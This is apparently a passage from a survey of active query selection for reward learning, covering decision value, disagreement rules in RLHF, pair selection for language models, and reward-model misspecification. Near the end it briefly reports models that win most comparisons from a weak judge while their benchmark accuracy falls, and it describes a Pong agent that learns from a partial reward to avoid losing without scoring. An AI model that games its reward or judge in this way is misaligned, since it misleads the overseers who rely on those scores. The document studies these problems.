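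In robotics, the decision value is also called *expected myopic gain*, a name from *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues. In 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh applied it to questions about which action a human operator would take in a given state. They compared it with a rule that selects the state where the operator's choice is most uncertain.

On a grid of 441 locations with 2,500 candidate reward functions, expected myopic gain chose the best first question at all four discount factors tested, as expected of a rule that optimizes the next question. It usually did better over five questions too, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the uncertainty rule did better on the fourth and fifth. In a driving simulation, the uncertainty rule scored each question about 200 times faster. It could therefore consider more questions, and it found better ones when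 there were less than about three seconds to choose. Expected myopic gain found better questions when there was more time.

A hybrid of the two rules did at least as well as either one alone at every time limit. It used the uncertainty rule to rank 16 random questions, then computed the decision value of the most promising ones until time ran out. This could also work in larger systems, because it runs the slow calculation on only a few questions.

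Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, made decision value practical for a robot that asks for help while it works. They train policies for a range of possible tasks in advance. At each step, the robot considers comparisons between two actions, computes how much each answer should improve its next action, and asks only if the best score exceeds a threshold. Using the stored policies avoids training a new one for every hypothetical answer, but it assumes the robot will soon know the task. Myers and colleagues argue that this optimistic assumption partly offsets the pessimistic assumption that the robot will ask no further questions.

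In the driving simulation, the method scored higher than random questioning and an uncertainty rule, and asked fewer questions on average. Participants in a user study also preferred its questions and its driving. This is direct evidence in favour of decision value, based on the behaviour of the final system. However, the setting was favourable, with one person, a known set of tasks and questions asked one at a time.

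### How disagreement became the usual rule

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. They wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, citing Akrour and colleagues for the idea, but left this method to future work. Instead, they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most.

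They called this a crude approximation, and their tests supported that description. They replaced disagreement with random selection on the robotics tasks, using 700 simulated answers and five runs, and on Atari games, using 5,500 answers and three runs. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. Disagreement can be high for behaviour that no good policy would produce, or because the models fit some clips badly.

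The result was clearer in another test, where all the questions came from the beginning of training and the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the volleys went on indefinitely. Asking throughout training keeps the questions close to what the current policy does, so the choice of questions partly reflects what decision value is meant to capture.

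Costs explain much of the choice. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari training run takes about a day and costs about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 human answers cost about $36, or less than a cent each. Choosing one question from 1,000 candidates by decision value, with a fresh training run for each of the two possible answers, would take 2,000 runs and cost about $50,000.

Later work sometimes uses the old name, value of information, for other rules. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives that name to a score computed as either disagreement or information gain, neither of which takes the policy into account. Lindner, Turchetta and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise that favors questions informative about the difference in total reward between policies that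 could plausibly be best. Their rule ignores uncertainty that none of these policies depends on, and it needed significantly fewer questions than earlier methods for similar or better performance. Like entropy search, it doesn't weigh a possible improvement by its size.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Three experiments from 2026 show how researchers now choose comparisons for language models: *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues), *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues), and a study by Melikidze and colleagues.

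| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing pairs | Most disagreement among 100 reward models | Most uncertain prompts, then the largest estimated gap in reward | Largest plausible gap in quality |
| Models trained | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Language models and reward models |
| Source of answers | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reward models and GPT-5 models | A large language model |
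| Main result | Under 20,000 answers matched 200,000 | No consistent gain over random pairs | One-sixth of the data matched or beat fixed datasets |

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, sample 16 responses to each prompt and ask about the pair for which the predicted choice varies most across the 100 reward models. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment, the rule selected "positive" and "Neutral". The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The score measures uncertainty in the reward model, and the policy affects it only by generating the 16 candidate responses.

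Question choice accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in answers. The baseline method collects all its answers before training the language model, while the new method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 answers and includes a change that keeps training stable. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version with the same continual updates but random pairs, and choosing pairs by disagreement did better. The thousandfold reduction they project at a million answers is an extrapolation.

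Oh and colleagues reached a more discouraging conclusion using direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection took about 20 times as long per round as random selection and didn't reliably produce better responses. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Training that model for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points under one judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score stayed level.

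The two results are compatible because the studies used different rules and training methods. Asghari and colleagues found that training without a reward model was not competitive in their setting. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and that rule does not directly measure what would be learned from the answers.

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the responses of 30 language models. The two that did best aim for a large difference in quality. One draws two reward functions at random, then pairs the best response under the first with the worst under the second. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to ask about near-ties because their answers are hardest to predict. It also proves a limit on how many answers the reward model needs.

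As this conflict shows, decision value leaves out a labelled pair's usefulness as a training example. If the system can already predict an answer, the answer hardly changes its beliefs, so $V$ is close to zero. But direct preference optimisation trains the model on the pair itself, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad response can improve the model even if nobody doubted which was better. A practitioner who trains on the pairs directly would need to add this benefit to the score.

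Before asking a question, none of the three studies estimates how much the answer would improve the final policy, although all three measure the trained models afterwards. Most of the surrounding theory doesn't include such an estimate either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the aim of active learning as a more accurate reward model. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer when it suggests looking for preference data that could dramatically improve a model's responses, noting that some data barely change them. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) works with the value of the penalised policy, but it explores by giving uncertain responses an optimistic reward and doesn't calculate the expected gain from an answer.

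### Batches, prompts and annotators

The computation required is only one reason decision value is rarely used in reward learning. Even information gain, which needs no planning, was long restricted to low-dimensional reward models, such as linear ones, because it requires samples from the posterior, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Decision value requires those samples or an equivalent, and also the best policy after each possible answer.

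Cohn and colleagues' work on delayed answers suggests a way to plan less often. If two mean reward functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the values of their best policies differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A program can therefore group hypothetical answers that lead to similar mean rewards and plan once per group. The possible error is $10\varepsilon$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ but $100\varepsilon$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives the distant future more weight, so the mean rewards within a group must then be ten times closer to keep the same error bound.

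Companies also collect answers in batches, because many people work at once and retraining after each answer would be slow. The decision value of a batch can be smaller or larger than the sum of its questions' values, because a second copy of a question may add little and two questions that have no value separately may be useful together. Computing this value exactly requires considering every combination of answers, and a batch of 64 questions has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. A program could simulate a few hundred combinations and build the batch one question at a time, but it would still have to compute a new mean reward and a new policy value for each simulation.

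*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats asking a person a question in every round as impractical, and uses *D-optimal design* to choose batches of questions. This method maximises the determinant of a matrix that adds up the information the questions give about each direction in the space of weights. Suppose there are two weights and the matrix starts with ones on its diagonal. Two questions about the first weight raise the determinant from 1 to 3, while one question about each raises it to 4. The method therefore avoids repetition with little computation, but it treats both weights as equally important even if only one affects the best policy.

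The prompts can also be chosen, but Asghari and colleagues work through a fixed list and leave prompt selection to future work. Decision value would favour a prompt whose answer improves responses to many other prompts, especially common ones. This advantage depends on the reward model capturing how an answer about a coding question, for example, should change its predictions for a medical one.

The statistical survey extends acquisition scores to pairs of a question and an annotator, so the scores can also help choose whom to ask. In the earlier four-option example, the question about A and B was worth 1.07 from someone who is wrong 10% of the time and 0.21 from someone who is wrong 30% of the time. A company could pay the first person up to five times as much for that answer. This comparison assumes that both people are trying to report the same preferences. If they want different things,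 someone must first decide how to weigh their interests, which a rule for choosing questions cannot do.

### When the reward model is wrong

A posterior can only contain reward functions that the model can express. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner barely minds noise but dislikes the vacuum cleaner because it frightens the dog, and the robot's model has no feature for the dog. When the owner chooses sweeping, the robot infers a noise weight of 2.5, although the true weight is 0.5.

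The robot must later choose between a dishwasher, worth 8 minus twice the noise weight, and washing by hand, worth 5. It expects the dishwasher to be worth 3, so it washes by hand. But the dishwasher, which doesn't bother the dog, would have been worth 7. If the robot assumes error-free answers, it is now certain of the noise weight, so every question has a decision value of zero. It would therefore stop asking, even though one more question could reveal the mistake.

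Information gain would fail here too, because no answer can reduce the uncertainty of a model that is already certain. But when the model is wrong and still uncertain, decision value has an additional weakness: it concentrates questions on the policies that look best, so it can miss errors about the others. The penalised score can also magnify errors. With $\beta = 1$, overestimating a response's reward by 5 multiplies its weight in the log-average by about 148.

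The same concentration can help when the model overrates a response but is still uncertain about it. A question that includes that response gives the annotator a chance to reject it. A rule based on disagreement between reward models might never select that pair, because models trained on the same answers can make the same mistake.

None of these studies tests decision value with a deliberately wrong reward model. The closest experiments concern the source of the answers. When Oh and colleagues trained models with a weak judge, the models often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%. Active selection did not reliably prevent this. Under a rule that calculated decision value from the same judge's answers, the rising scores would have counted as progress.

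The model of the answers can also be wrong. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider annotators who must pick one of two responses they cannot compare. For example, one response might be kinder and the other more honest, and the annotator might care a great deal about both. Such annotators may choose differently each time, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that they will look irrational to the system. Under a probit or logistic model, the reversals would count as evidence of a near-tie, so the system would assign little value to asking more.

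Letting people answer "I can't compare these" is a simple precaution. Christiano and colleagues did this and left those pairs out of the data. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which stops a single surprising answer from making the model too certain.

Another precaution is to reserve some of the budget for randomly chosen questions and check how well the reward model predicts their answers. Questions chosen by the rule can't provide a fair test, because the rule selects them using the model's own estimates of what matters. If the model's predictions on the random questions are much less accurate than its predicted probabilities imply, a low decision value is no reason to stop asking questions.
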